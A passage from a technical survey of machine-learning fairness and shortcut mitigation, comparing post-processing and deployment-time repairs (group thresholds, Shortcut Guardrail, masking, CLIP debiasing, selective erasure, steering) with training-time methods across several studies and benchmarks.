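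The proof is another simulation. Take any classifier f(X, A) that satisfies equalised odds. Someone who knows only that R = r and A = a can draw a random input X′ from those with this score and group, and output f(X′, a). Since R is already the probability of label 1, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label. The simulated output therefore has the same error rates in each group as f, and the same expected loss. (In the earlier terms, R and A are sufficient for the label.)

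In practice, the repairer sets thresholds instead of drawing inputs. Each threshold gives a group a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and choosing at random between two thresholds gives rates in between. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so the repairer picks the best pair that all groups can reach. The group whose labels are hardest to predict limits the rates available to the others.

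In the two-feature example, using a threshold of 0.8 when S indicates label 1 and 0.2 when it indicates label 0 makes the model's predictions match C exactly, so the adjusted model is right 80% of the time. Because equalised odds is equivalent to shortcut invariance here, no training-time method can produce a more accurate shortcut-invariant classifier.

However, the theorem assumes that whoever sets the thresholds knows how score, group and label vary together, which usually requires labelled examples with recorded groups. The group of each new input must also be known. The theorem also assumes an exact score, and real scores are never exact. For an inexact score, Hardt and colleagues bound the extra loss by 2√2 · d when losses lie between 0 and 1. Here d is the largest difference, over all thresholds, labels and groups, between the share of cases above the threshold under the actual score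 and the share under the optimal score. If d is 0.02, the extra loss is at most about 0.057.

### Where post-processing fails

A model can be optimal for its own objective and still be nearly useless as a starting point for repair. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example in which the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A protected attribute A matches the label with probability 1 − ε, and another feature X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is below 1/4. A and X are independent given the label. With ε = 0.1, this is the same as the two-feature example, with S as A and C as X.

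The argument has four steps:

1. When A and X conflict, the odds favour A's label by 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is always more than 2 to 1. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore copies A and ignores X.
2. Post-processing sees only the prediction and A, which are now identical. All it can choose is how often to output 1 for each value of A.
3. Equalised odds force those two frequencies to be equal. The output then carries no information about the label and is wrong half the time.
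4. Using X alone satisfies equalised odds and is wrong only a fraction 2ε of the time.

The error rate after post-processing is 50% at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, while the best fair classifier's error rate is 20% at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.01.

This doesn't contradict the positive theorem, because the repairer here sees only hard labels, not scores. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) make the same point to defend their own method in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*. A repairer who could see the four probabilities would get 80% accuracy from the same training run.

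Post-processing can fail even when it has access to scores. Woodworth and colleagues also consider linear predictors that may use only one feature. The one that minimises squared error uses A and, with ε = 0.1, outputs 0.9 or 0.1. The best fair correction is a constant 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, whereas a one-feature predictor based on X gets 0.16. The trained model contains nothing about X, so better access to the model would not help. This example fully satisfies the premise that training loses relevant information.

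They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, but they still use post-processing. They recommend training under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the labelled data, then post-processing the result with the other half. The constraint alone gives a weaker guarantee because a complex model can satisfy it on the training examples and still violate it on new ones. Post-processing adjusts only a few numbers, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as the model becomes more complex.

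They also show that under a weaker criterion, which constrains only correlations, correcting the best linear predictor after training gives as low a squared error as imposing the criterion during training. In the two-feature example, with the features coded as −1 and +1, ordinary linear regression puts a weight of 0.28 on C and 0.67 on S. The correction changes these to 0.60 and 0, the same weights as a regression on C alone.

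### A comparison of 11,000 models

How often real models resemble this construction is an empirical question. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained and evaluated 11,000 models on 11 tasks drawn from six datasets. Five of the datasets come from a US Census survey and have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, and the sixth is a survey of medical expenditure. The tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage, with race as the protected attribute.

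For each task, the study ran 20 training procedures with 50 random settings each. Four were ordinary: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 added a fairness method that changes either the data or the training.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons of fairness methods had two flaws. Studies often compared post-processing that satisfied equalised odds exactly with other methods that satisfied it only approximately, which is easier. They also compared methods built on different base models, so a method might have appeared better only because its base model was better.

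They addressed the first flaw with a version of post-processing that allows any chosen amount of fairness violation. They addressed the second with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and picks the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness. Unprocessed accuracy reflects the quality of a model's underlying scores, so models trained under different constraints can be compared. They then chose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, post-processed it to each level of violation, and compared it with all 1,000 models on separate test data.

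Post-processing this one model matched or beat every other model at every level of violation, within the 95% confidence intervals, in all 11 tasks. This is strong evidence that group thresholds are enough on data of this kind when the score is good, but weaker evidence that training methods don't matter. In three of the five main Census tasks, the chosen model came from a fairness method, so the best result combined a training-time method with post-processing. The model was also chosen as the best of 1,000, which isn't possible for someone repairing a single finished model.

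The bad cases described by Woodworth and colleagues did not arise in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Cruz and Hardt suggest this is because gradient boosting gets close to the true probabilities on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

### Other post-processing algorithms

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's algorithm targets a different criterion, statistical parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in every group. It shifts the threshold for each group and randomises predictions in a narrow band of scores around that threshold. They prove that its error rate approaches the best possible under parity as the sample grows and the band narrows, apart from a term for the average error in the model's probabilities. In their experiments, which included deep networks, it performed about as well as in-training methods.

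Statistical parity is the wrong target for shortcut mitigation, though. In the two-feature example, the best invariant rule uses C alone. It predicts label 1 for 74% of training inputs where S points to 1 and for 26% of the others, so parity would forbid it. Parity also generally fails to hold after a shift. Asiaee and Aryan prove that when the label's frequency changes within groups, an informative classifier can satisfy parity both before and after only if the changes happen to balance.

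Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) link post-processing and in-training methods more closely in *FRAPPÉ*. They turn an in-training fairness penalty into post-processing by learning a correction to add to the frozen model's score. The correction must reduce the penalty while keeping the scores close to the originals. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, they prove that this objective equals the in-training objective plus a constant, so both have the same solution at every penalty strength.

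The reason is instructive. The training loss of such a model with weights θ has the form

L(θ) = F(θ) − θ · G,

where F depends only on the inputs, and the labels enter only through the vector G. At the weights that minimise the loss, the gradient of F equals G. The trained weights therefore reveal G, and someone who also has the unlabelled training inputs can work out how much any other weights would raise the loss. For this purpose, the weights have lost nothing that the labels contained. The fairness penalty still needs examples with recorded groups and, for equalised odds, labels.

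The proof doesn't cover neural networks more generally. In experiments on several standard datasets, the post-processed versions achieved trade-offs between fairness and error similar to those of the in-training methods, and did better when few examples had group labels.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an in-training algorithm and a post-processing algorithm for tasks with any number of labels, and proves that both approach the same optimal trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The post-processing algorithm approaches this optimum only if its estimates of the label and group probabilities approach the true values. Using both algorithms together usually gave a result between those of the two used separately. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the in-training algorithm, which needs more computation,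 acts on bias in the model's internal representation, while post-processing adjusts only the outputs.

The practical results are more mixed. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic data with noise added for privacy and reported that post-processing was the most reliable stage at which to act. But Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that group thresholds reduced disparity in only 9 of 14 cases where it was large, and increased it in 3 of 4 where it was already small. Each of the five failures in the high-disparity cases reversed when Narla either left out very small groups or fitted the thresholds on held-out data instead of the training data. Narla did not test in-training constraints, so these failures don't show that training would have done better.

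### Labels, groups and the test distribution

Most fairness post-processing fits its thresholds on labelled data with known groups, so it would not count as deployment-time repair in the sense used here. Its success, like that of last-layer retraining, is little evidence of whether repair can work without labels.

If the score were exact, unlabelled inputs from the training distribution would be enough, because the score gives the share of each label. But a repairer's inputs come from deployment, where the shortcut has changed. In the two-feature example, among test inputs where S points to 1, the model's average probability of label 1 is 77%, while the true share is 10%. Asiaee and Aryan's method adapts thresholds for statistical parity without labels from the new population, but it needs labelled data from the old one.

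*CAFP* (2026) lists equalised-odds post-processing as needing the protected attribute of each new input, though not retraining or access to the model's internals. A bank may have this attribute on file, but when the attribute is the background of a photograph, someone must know that it matters and then detect it. In principle, detection need not be perfect. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best fair classifier can still be a threshold correction of the ordinary one, with thresholds that depend on each input's probability of belonging to each group, but those probabilities must also be accurate.

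Fairness studies also usually test on the training distribution, where ignoring a predictive attribute tends to reduce accuracy. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a version of this for methods that remove group information from a model's internal representation. A well-trained model encodes that information only if it helps predict the label, so removing it must make predictions worse when the test data follow the training distribution. Removing it can help when the distribution shifts. A fairness method that reduces accuracy on an ordinary benchmark may therefore be good at mitigating shortcuts, and methods may rank differently after a shift.

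The equivalence between equalised odds and shortcut invariance partly closes this gap. A model from Cruz and Hardt's comparison with an equalised odds violation of 0.05 would lose at most five percentage points of accuracy if the relation between race and the label changed and everything else about the groups stayed the same. Their experiments did not test whether that condition holds.

Extending their result to images and text also requires scores close to the true training probabilities. A strong shortcut can make these scores inaccurate, as apparently happened in the mathematics task of Matton and colleagues. Group thresholds would have had to use the same inaccurate scores.

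## Experiments that compare the two kinds of fix

Cruz and Hardt's large comparison covered only tabular data. Experiments on text and images have been smaller, and few gave both kinds of fix the same information.

### Shortcut Guardrail

Shortcut Guardrail, the adapter method that Li and colleagues proposed for language models, starts by using gradients to find the words that a prediction depends on. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the predicted label's score would change if those numbers changed slightly. A large gradient therefore marks an influential token. If a model has learned that the name of a famous director signals a positive film review, the name will tend to have a large gradient. The calculation uses the model's own predicted label, so it doesn't need the true one.

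The second step, masked contrastive learning, trains the adapter to keep the representation of a text similar when one token is missing. Contrastive objectives usually also push the representations of different texts apart, because otherwise an adapter could succeed by representing every text identically.

After this training, a single token should have less influence on the prediction. That weakens a shortcut contained in one word, but not evidence spread through the whole text, since most of it remains when one word is removed. The result of Lin and colleagues that shortcuts can't be identified without outside knowledge still applies. Here, the outside knowledge is the assumption that shortcuts are concentrated in single tokens and core features are not. Where one word properly determines the label, as "not" can in a sentence pair, the same objective would weaken a core feature.

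Li and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, toxicity and natural language inference, with both naturally occurring shortcuts and ones they inserted. Wizwand's *Sentiment Analysis on Yelp-ST* and its companion pages, on a website that collects benchmark scores, list results from April 2026 for four other methods. Besides ordinary training, these are:

- JTT (Just Train Twice), which trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.
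- DFR, the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues.
- NFL, which limits how far fine-tuning moves a language model from its pretrained state.

The table gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Test set | Ordinary training | JTT | DFR | NFL | Shortcut Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp-ST (reviews) | 35.5 / 3.0 | 44.0 / 26.6 | 37.3 / 4.0 | 44.9 / 15.7 | 48.8 / 35.3 |
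| Yelp-Syn (reviews) | 41.9 / 3.5 | 49.0 / 33.3 | 43.5 / 20.6 | 47.1 / 18.0 | 53.0 / 22.0 |
| CivilComments, inserted shortcut | 52.2 / 21.6 | 53.2 / 20.8 | 53.6 / 24.0 | 53.6 / 26.0 | 57.2 / 39.6 |
| MultiNLI, inserted shortcut | 27.0 / 1 | 26.8 / 3 | 27.3 / 1 | 4.8 / 3 | 32.3 / 1 |

Shortcut Guardrail has the highest overall accuracy on all four. According to PulseAugur's summary of the revised paper, the method matches or exceeds training-time baselines, but not all of these earlier scores support that. In Wizwand's *Sentiment Analysis on Yelp-Syn*, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 11 points higher than Shortcut Guardrail's. Wizwand's *GoEmo*, which covers emotion classification, lists a best accuracy of 63% on one test, compared with 60.7% for Shortcut Guardrail. The revised paper may contain different experiments, so these exceptions may not apply to it.

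The absolute scores matter more than the ranking, because none of these methods, whether applied during training or at deployment, is close to a good solution on MultiNLI or CivilComments with injected shortcuts. Shortcut Guardrail ranks first in Wizwand's *Natural Language Inference on MultiNLI controlled shortcut injection* with 32.3%, but random guessing among the three labels would get 33%. The best figure in Wizwand's *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection* is 39.6%, below the 50% worst-group accuracy expected from a coin toss.

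The baselines also look weak. DFR, which retrains the last layer on held-out data, raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, but it gains one point on Yelp-ST. Perhaps the fine-tuned model had lost the core feature, or DFR had no balanced data. Alavi notes that both DFR and JTT need group annotations for training or validation, so their results depend heavily on the annotations the experimenter supplies.

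In this comparison, the baselines had labelled training data, while Shortcut Guardrail had unlabelled inputs and an assumption about where shortcuts are. Wizwand's pages don't list tuning budgets. The scores are some evidence that today's deployment-time methods can do better than today's training-time ones, but they don't show how the best possible methods would compare.

### Masking the same words at different moments

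A more controlled comparison is five years older. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, masked one list of shortcut words during training, at inference, or both. They built the list in three steps:

1. Rank words by how much attention a BERT classifier pays to them, taking account of its prediction.
2. Compare the rankings on two datasets for the same task, and keep words that matter in only one of them. A director's name may matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews.
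3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms, and keep it if the classifier's accuracy changes substantially. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive.

Human annotators then judged how many of the top 50 words were shortcuts. For film reviews, only 2% were shortcuts after the first step and 32% after all three, compared with 78% and 100% for kitchen products. When Wang and colleagues replaced attention with a gradient-based score, the final figure for film reviews was 34%. So the words that most influence a model are often words that ought to influence it. Shortcut Guardrail can tolerate some of this because it weakens single words instead of deleting them, but it has no equivalent of the second and third steps.

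The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first row averages six transfers between film, kitchen and electronics reviews. The other rows use biographies of surgeons and physicians, where the shortcut is gendered words. That dataset keeps only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender predicts profession.

| Test | No masking | At inference | In training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
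| New type of review | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Biographies of men | 94.0 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| Biographies of women | 99.5 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 99.1 |
| All biographies | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 97.3 |

On reviews, masking in training beat masking at inference in all six transfers, though never by more than 1.3 points.

The results for biographies are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues emphasise the accuracy gap between men and women, which falls from 5.5 points to 0.9 with masking in training and to 4.1 with masking at inference. But masking in training narrowed the gap mostly by lowering accuracy for women by seven points. Accuracy for whichever gender the model did worse on was 94.0% without masking, 92.3% with masking at inference, 92.4% with masking in training and 94.5% with both. By that measure, masking at either stage alone reduced accuracy by about the same amount, and only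 masking at both stages improved it.

A likely reason is that masking only in training or only at test time makes the training and test texts differ. The model is either trained on complete biographies and tested on ones with gaps, or trained on masked biographies and tested on ones containing words such as "she" that were removed from its training data. Matton and colleagues' repair avoids this problem by assuming that every edited text could have occurred in training.

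They also report that, among kitchen reviews that contained shortcut words and that the original model got wrong, masking in training corrected 24% and masking at inference corrected 18%. These figures make masking look better than it is, because the original model scores zero on this set by construction and no change could lower its score. On all the kitchen reviews with shortcut words, accuracy was 99.15% both before and after masking in training, so masking must have introduced as many errors as it removed. With masking at inference, accuracy was 99.21%.

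This is still one of the fairer comparisons available, because it used the same type of model and the same word list at training and at deployment, and masking leaves little to tune. The training-time side also had the labelled data, which is the difference under test. However, the third step needs labels to measure accuracy, so someone with only the finished model could not have produced the list. The experiment tests the claim about existing methods for one simple intervention and fairly mild shifts. Training had a small advantage on reviews, and neither side had an advantage on biographies.

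### Debiasing a frozen vision-language model

In those experiments someone had already identified the shortcut. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, found that knowing the shortcut may not be enough. They worked with CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space, so that a picture lies close to its description. People use a frozen CLIP as a classifier in two ways. The cosine rule picks the class whose written description lies closest to the image, and needs no labelled images. A linear head is a small classifier trained on CLIP's features of labelled images.

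Several methods try to remove a shortcut from CLIP's features by describing it in words, finding the matching direction in the feature space, and projecting the features so they no longer vary along it. RoboShot, PRISM and a simpler variant called PRISM-mini use a language model to guess the shortcut from the class names, while FairerCLIP relies on the user to name it.

UrbanCars, an image benchmark with two classes of vehicle, is a difficult test because it has two shortcuts, the background and an object placed beside the vehicle. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) over images in which both shortcuts have shifted. "True shortcuts" marks results for which Mertia and colleagues replaced the language model's guesses with prompts that name the background and the object.

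| Method | Cosine rule | Linear head |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.00 | 38.71 |
| RoboShot | 0.00 | 8.06 |
| PRISM | 1.61 | 3.23 |
| PRISM, true shortcuts | 30.65 | 17.74 |
| PRISM-mini | 6.45 | 11.29 |
| PRISM-mini, true shortcuts | 9.68 | 20.97 |
| FairerCLIP | 58.06 | 8.06 |
| SEM | 61.29 | same as no debiasing |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 81.18 | 81.18 |

With a linear head, naming the right shortcuts helped PRISM and PRISM-mini, but both remained well below the 38.71% of a classifier with no debiasing. Average accuracy also fell, from 81.18% to 67.94% for PRISM and 76.61% for PRISM-mini, so the methods did not trade average accuracy for robustness.

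Mertia and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the directions for the two shortcuts overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. At that angle, about 81% of the second direction's length remains. But a projection that removed both directions at once would leave neither, so overlap can't fully explain the result. Their other explanation, that the projections also remove features that separate the classes, better fits the fall in average accuracy.

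The results in the cosine column are less discouraging for repair. Naming the true shortcuts raised PRISM's score from 1.61% to 30.65%, while CLIP without debiasing scored zero. PRISM did worse than no debiasing only when the baseline was a classifier trained on labelled images.

#### A fix that uses the labels

Their own method needs no description of the shortcut. They looked at pairs of training images from different classes that CLIP places very close together. Of the 986 closest pairs, 94.8% share a background or an object, compared with 18.1% of all 16 million cross-class pairs. The method learns one linear map that pushes such close pairs apart and pulls together images of the same class that lie far apart. CLIP stays frozen, and the map has about 0.59 million weights to CLIP's some 300 million.

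Mertia and colleagues call this post-hoc debiasing, but under the division used here it is a training-time method because it uses the class labels of the training images. A linear map was enough to reach 81.18%, so the frozen features contained most of what the task required. This agrees with the evidence from last-layer retraining.

SEM needs no labelled images. It suppresses parts of the class descriptions that respond to many unrelated captions, and it does not change the image features. On UrbanCars it is 20 points behind the method with labels. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs where the task is to judge age and the shortcut is a demographic attribute, the gap depends on how many training images are exceptions to the shortcut. Under the cosine rule, SEM's worst-group accuracy was 88.4% regardless of the training data. The method with labels did about the same (88.0%) when 0.5% of the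 training images were exceptions, but reached 95.5%, about seven points above SEM, when 5% were. The two methods use different algorithms, so some of the gap may come from their design rather than from the labels.

Every method used the same frozen CLIP encoder on a given benchmark, and Mertia and colleagues report that they tuned every setting of every competing method, but the methods did not have equal information. The encoder had not been trained on UrbanCars, so the labelled images were new to it, and the chain from training data to weights does not describe this case. They also did not retrain the encoder against the shortcuts, which would have been the full training-time alternative. The study therefore tests existing methods, and it shows most clearly that correctly identifying a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a given repair can remove it cleanly.

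### Erasing or steering a feature at both moments

Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared four training-time methods with LEACE, which is applied after training, in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*. LEACE changes a model's internal representation as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict a protected attribute from it. Two of the training-time methods use adversarial training for a similar aim. A second network tries to predict the attribute, and the main network's loss rises when it succeeds. The other two methods rebalance the data.

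Erasing the attribute from every input cut accuracy from 96.7% to 64.0% on a dataset of biographies where occupation and gender were strongly linked. This is probably because much of what predicts gender there also predicts occupation. Kuzmin and colleagues therefore use the erased version only where the model's probabilities with and without erasure differ by more than a threshold. This selective erasure gave 93.2% accuracy on the same dataset.

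The table gives a combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and a measure of how equally the model treats the groups, and higher is better. The other dataset contains tweets, and its attribute is the author's dialect.

| Dataset | No debiasing | Best training-time method | Erase everywhere | Erase selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, imbalanced | 69.4 | 74.4 | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| Tweets, balanced | 70.7 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
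| Biographies, imbalanced | 93.5 | 96.0 | 69.6 | 94.9 |
| Biographies, balanced | 91.1 | 94.9 | 67.5 | 93.9 |

Among the existing methods tested, selective erasure, which is applied at deployment, matches the best training-time method on tweets and falls about a point short on biographies. Its lead on balanced tweets is smaller than the variation between runs. All the methods used the same base models and had access to the protected attribute, but the training-time methods used the full training set, while the erasure methods used only 20% of it, plus part of a validation set to choose the threshold. The deficit on biographies could therefore come from having less data rather than from being applied after training.

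#### Steering

Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity to encourage or discourage some behaviour. In two 2026 studies, steering worked far better when applied during training than at inference, though neither study was about shortcuts.

*Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) used steering to vary a model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning and rewarded the successful ones. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 25.5% on mathematics after standard reinforcement learning. Steering that model at inference gave 25.8%, steering during training instead gave 30.3%, and doing both gave 30.9%. On tasks outside the training distribution, a rough check on general ability, the scores were 35.5%, 35.8%, 41.3% and 41.4% in the same order, so neither kind of steering harmed performance on those tasks.

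*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained models to describe their own hidden behaviours, using a direction that represents the behaviour. In a test where the behaviour was switching to French, training with the direction produced a clean description for 89% of prompts. Applying the direction only at inference did so for 8%, even after a search over layers, strengths and a cap to keep the output stable. The two methods ran on different generation software, but this small difference is unlikely to explain the 81-point gap.

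Both results make sense if training can build on what steering produces. In the mathematics study, steering produced new attempts, then training rewarded the good ones and updated the weights accordingly. Steering at inference lacks this second stage of rewards and weight updates. Removing a shortcut means stopping the model from using a feature it already has, rather than teaching it something new, so the second stage may matter much less if the model still holds the core feature. These studies support the claim that existing deployment-time methods fall short only for skills that a model must acquire.

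### What a win over a baseline can prove

Suppose that a repair has a lower loss than some training-time baseline. The theory then gives

R(D) ≤ R(W) ≤ loss of the repair < loss of the baseline.

The bound is R(D) ≤ R(W), where R(D) and R(W) are the lowest losses that anyone can reach from the training data and from the trained weights, respectively. A deployment-time method can beat a training-time baseline by any margin without contradicting this bound, because the win shows only that the baseline did not make the best use of the data.

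When a deployment-time repair does worse in a comparison, that also proves little about the best possible repair. Even when PRISM does worse than no debiasing, a better projection may exist, as the linear map of Mertia and colleagues suggests.

An experiment can settle one of the claims about the best possible methods, but only where the optimum is known. In simulated data like the two-feature example, no rule has a worst-group accuracy above 80%, so a deployment-time repair that reaches 80% refutes the general claim that such methods cannot equal training-time ones. On real benchmarks nobody knows R(D), so even if the best known methods of each kind tie, both might be far from it.

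### A fairer comparison

An experiment to isolate how much the labelled data help after training would start from one trained model and vary two resources separately. Let W be the model's weights, D its labelled training data and B an unlabelled test batch.

| | No test batch | Same test batch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | W | W and B |
| Weights and labelled training data | W and D | W, D and B |

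The difference between the rows measures what the training data add to the weights, and the difference between the columns measures what the batch adds. Most of the comparisons above change both the row and the column, or change the algorithm at the same time, so they mix several effects.

A fair experiment must let a developer who has the training data use the deployment-time repair too. Otherwise it compares two algorithms rather than two sets of resources. The developer's options should include ordinary training followed by the repair, retraining to discourage the shortcut, and both together, as in Wang and colleagues' combined masking.

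Experiments should give the deployment-time and training-time methods the same information about the shortcut. Shortcut Guardrail and *DBR* (2025) are a natural pair to compare because they rest on nearly the same idea. *DBR* is a training-time method that masks shortcut tokens and penalises the model if its output probabilities change as a result. An experimenter could give both methods the same list of suspect words and the same pretrained model, then measure how much *DBR*'s access to labels and its earlier start contribute.

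Tuning is harder to equalise. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a study of medical images, proposes a special tuning procedure because such methods are very sensitive to the strength of their penalties. Giving both sides the same number of trials is not enough if one side chooses its settings on labelled, group-balanced data, which someone repairing a model at deployment would not have. One solution is to choose all settings on other tasks and then leave them unchanged, much as Matton and colleagues set their thresholds in advance.

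*Where to Intervene?* shows how to check for such problems after the fact. Its fairness benchmark favoured post-processing, but post-processing had been calibrated on real held-out data. The study therefore repeated those runs with calibration data that met the same privacy rules as the rest. It also tuned two of the in-training methods further, which improved some individual results but did not change the overall ranking.

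The test needs two versions that differ in how much computation each fix gets. A company could use the version with equal budgets to choose between the fixes. The other version would give each fix enough computation that more would no longer help, so its result would come closer to the quantities in the bound.

The shortcut's strength should vary too, because a model trained on a nearly perfect shortcut keeps less information about the core feature. At test time, the shortcut should hold in some runs, disappear in others and reverse in the rest. The results should include worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and calibration, since a fix can succeed on one measure and fail on another.

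Finally, experimenters need to define "match" before the experiment starts. With only three or five runs per method, they may miss a real difference because the runs vary too much. They could, for instance, count two methods as matching if the whole confidence interval for their difference in worst-group accuracy lies within two percentage points of zero, and then run enough seeds to make the interval narrow enough for that test.
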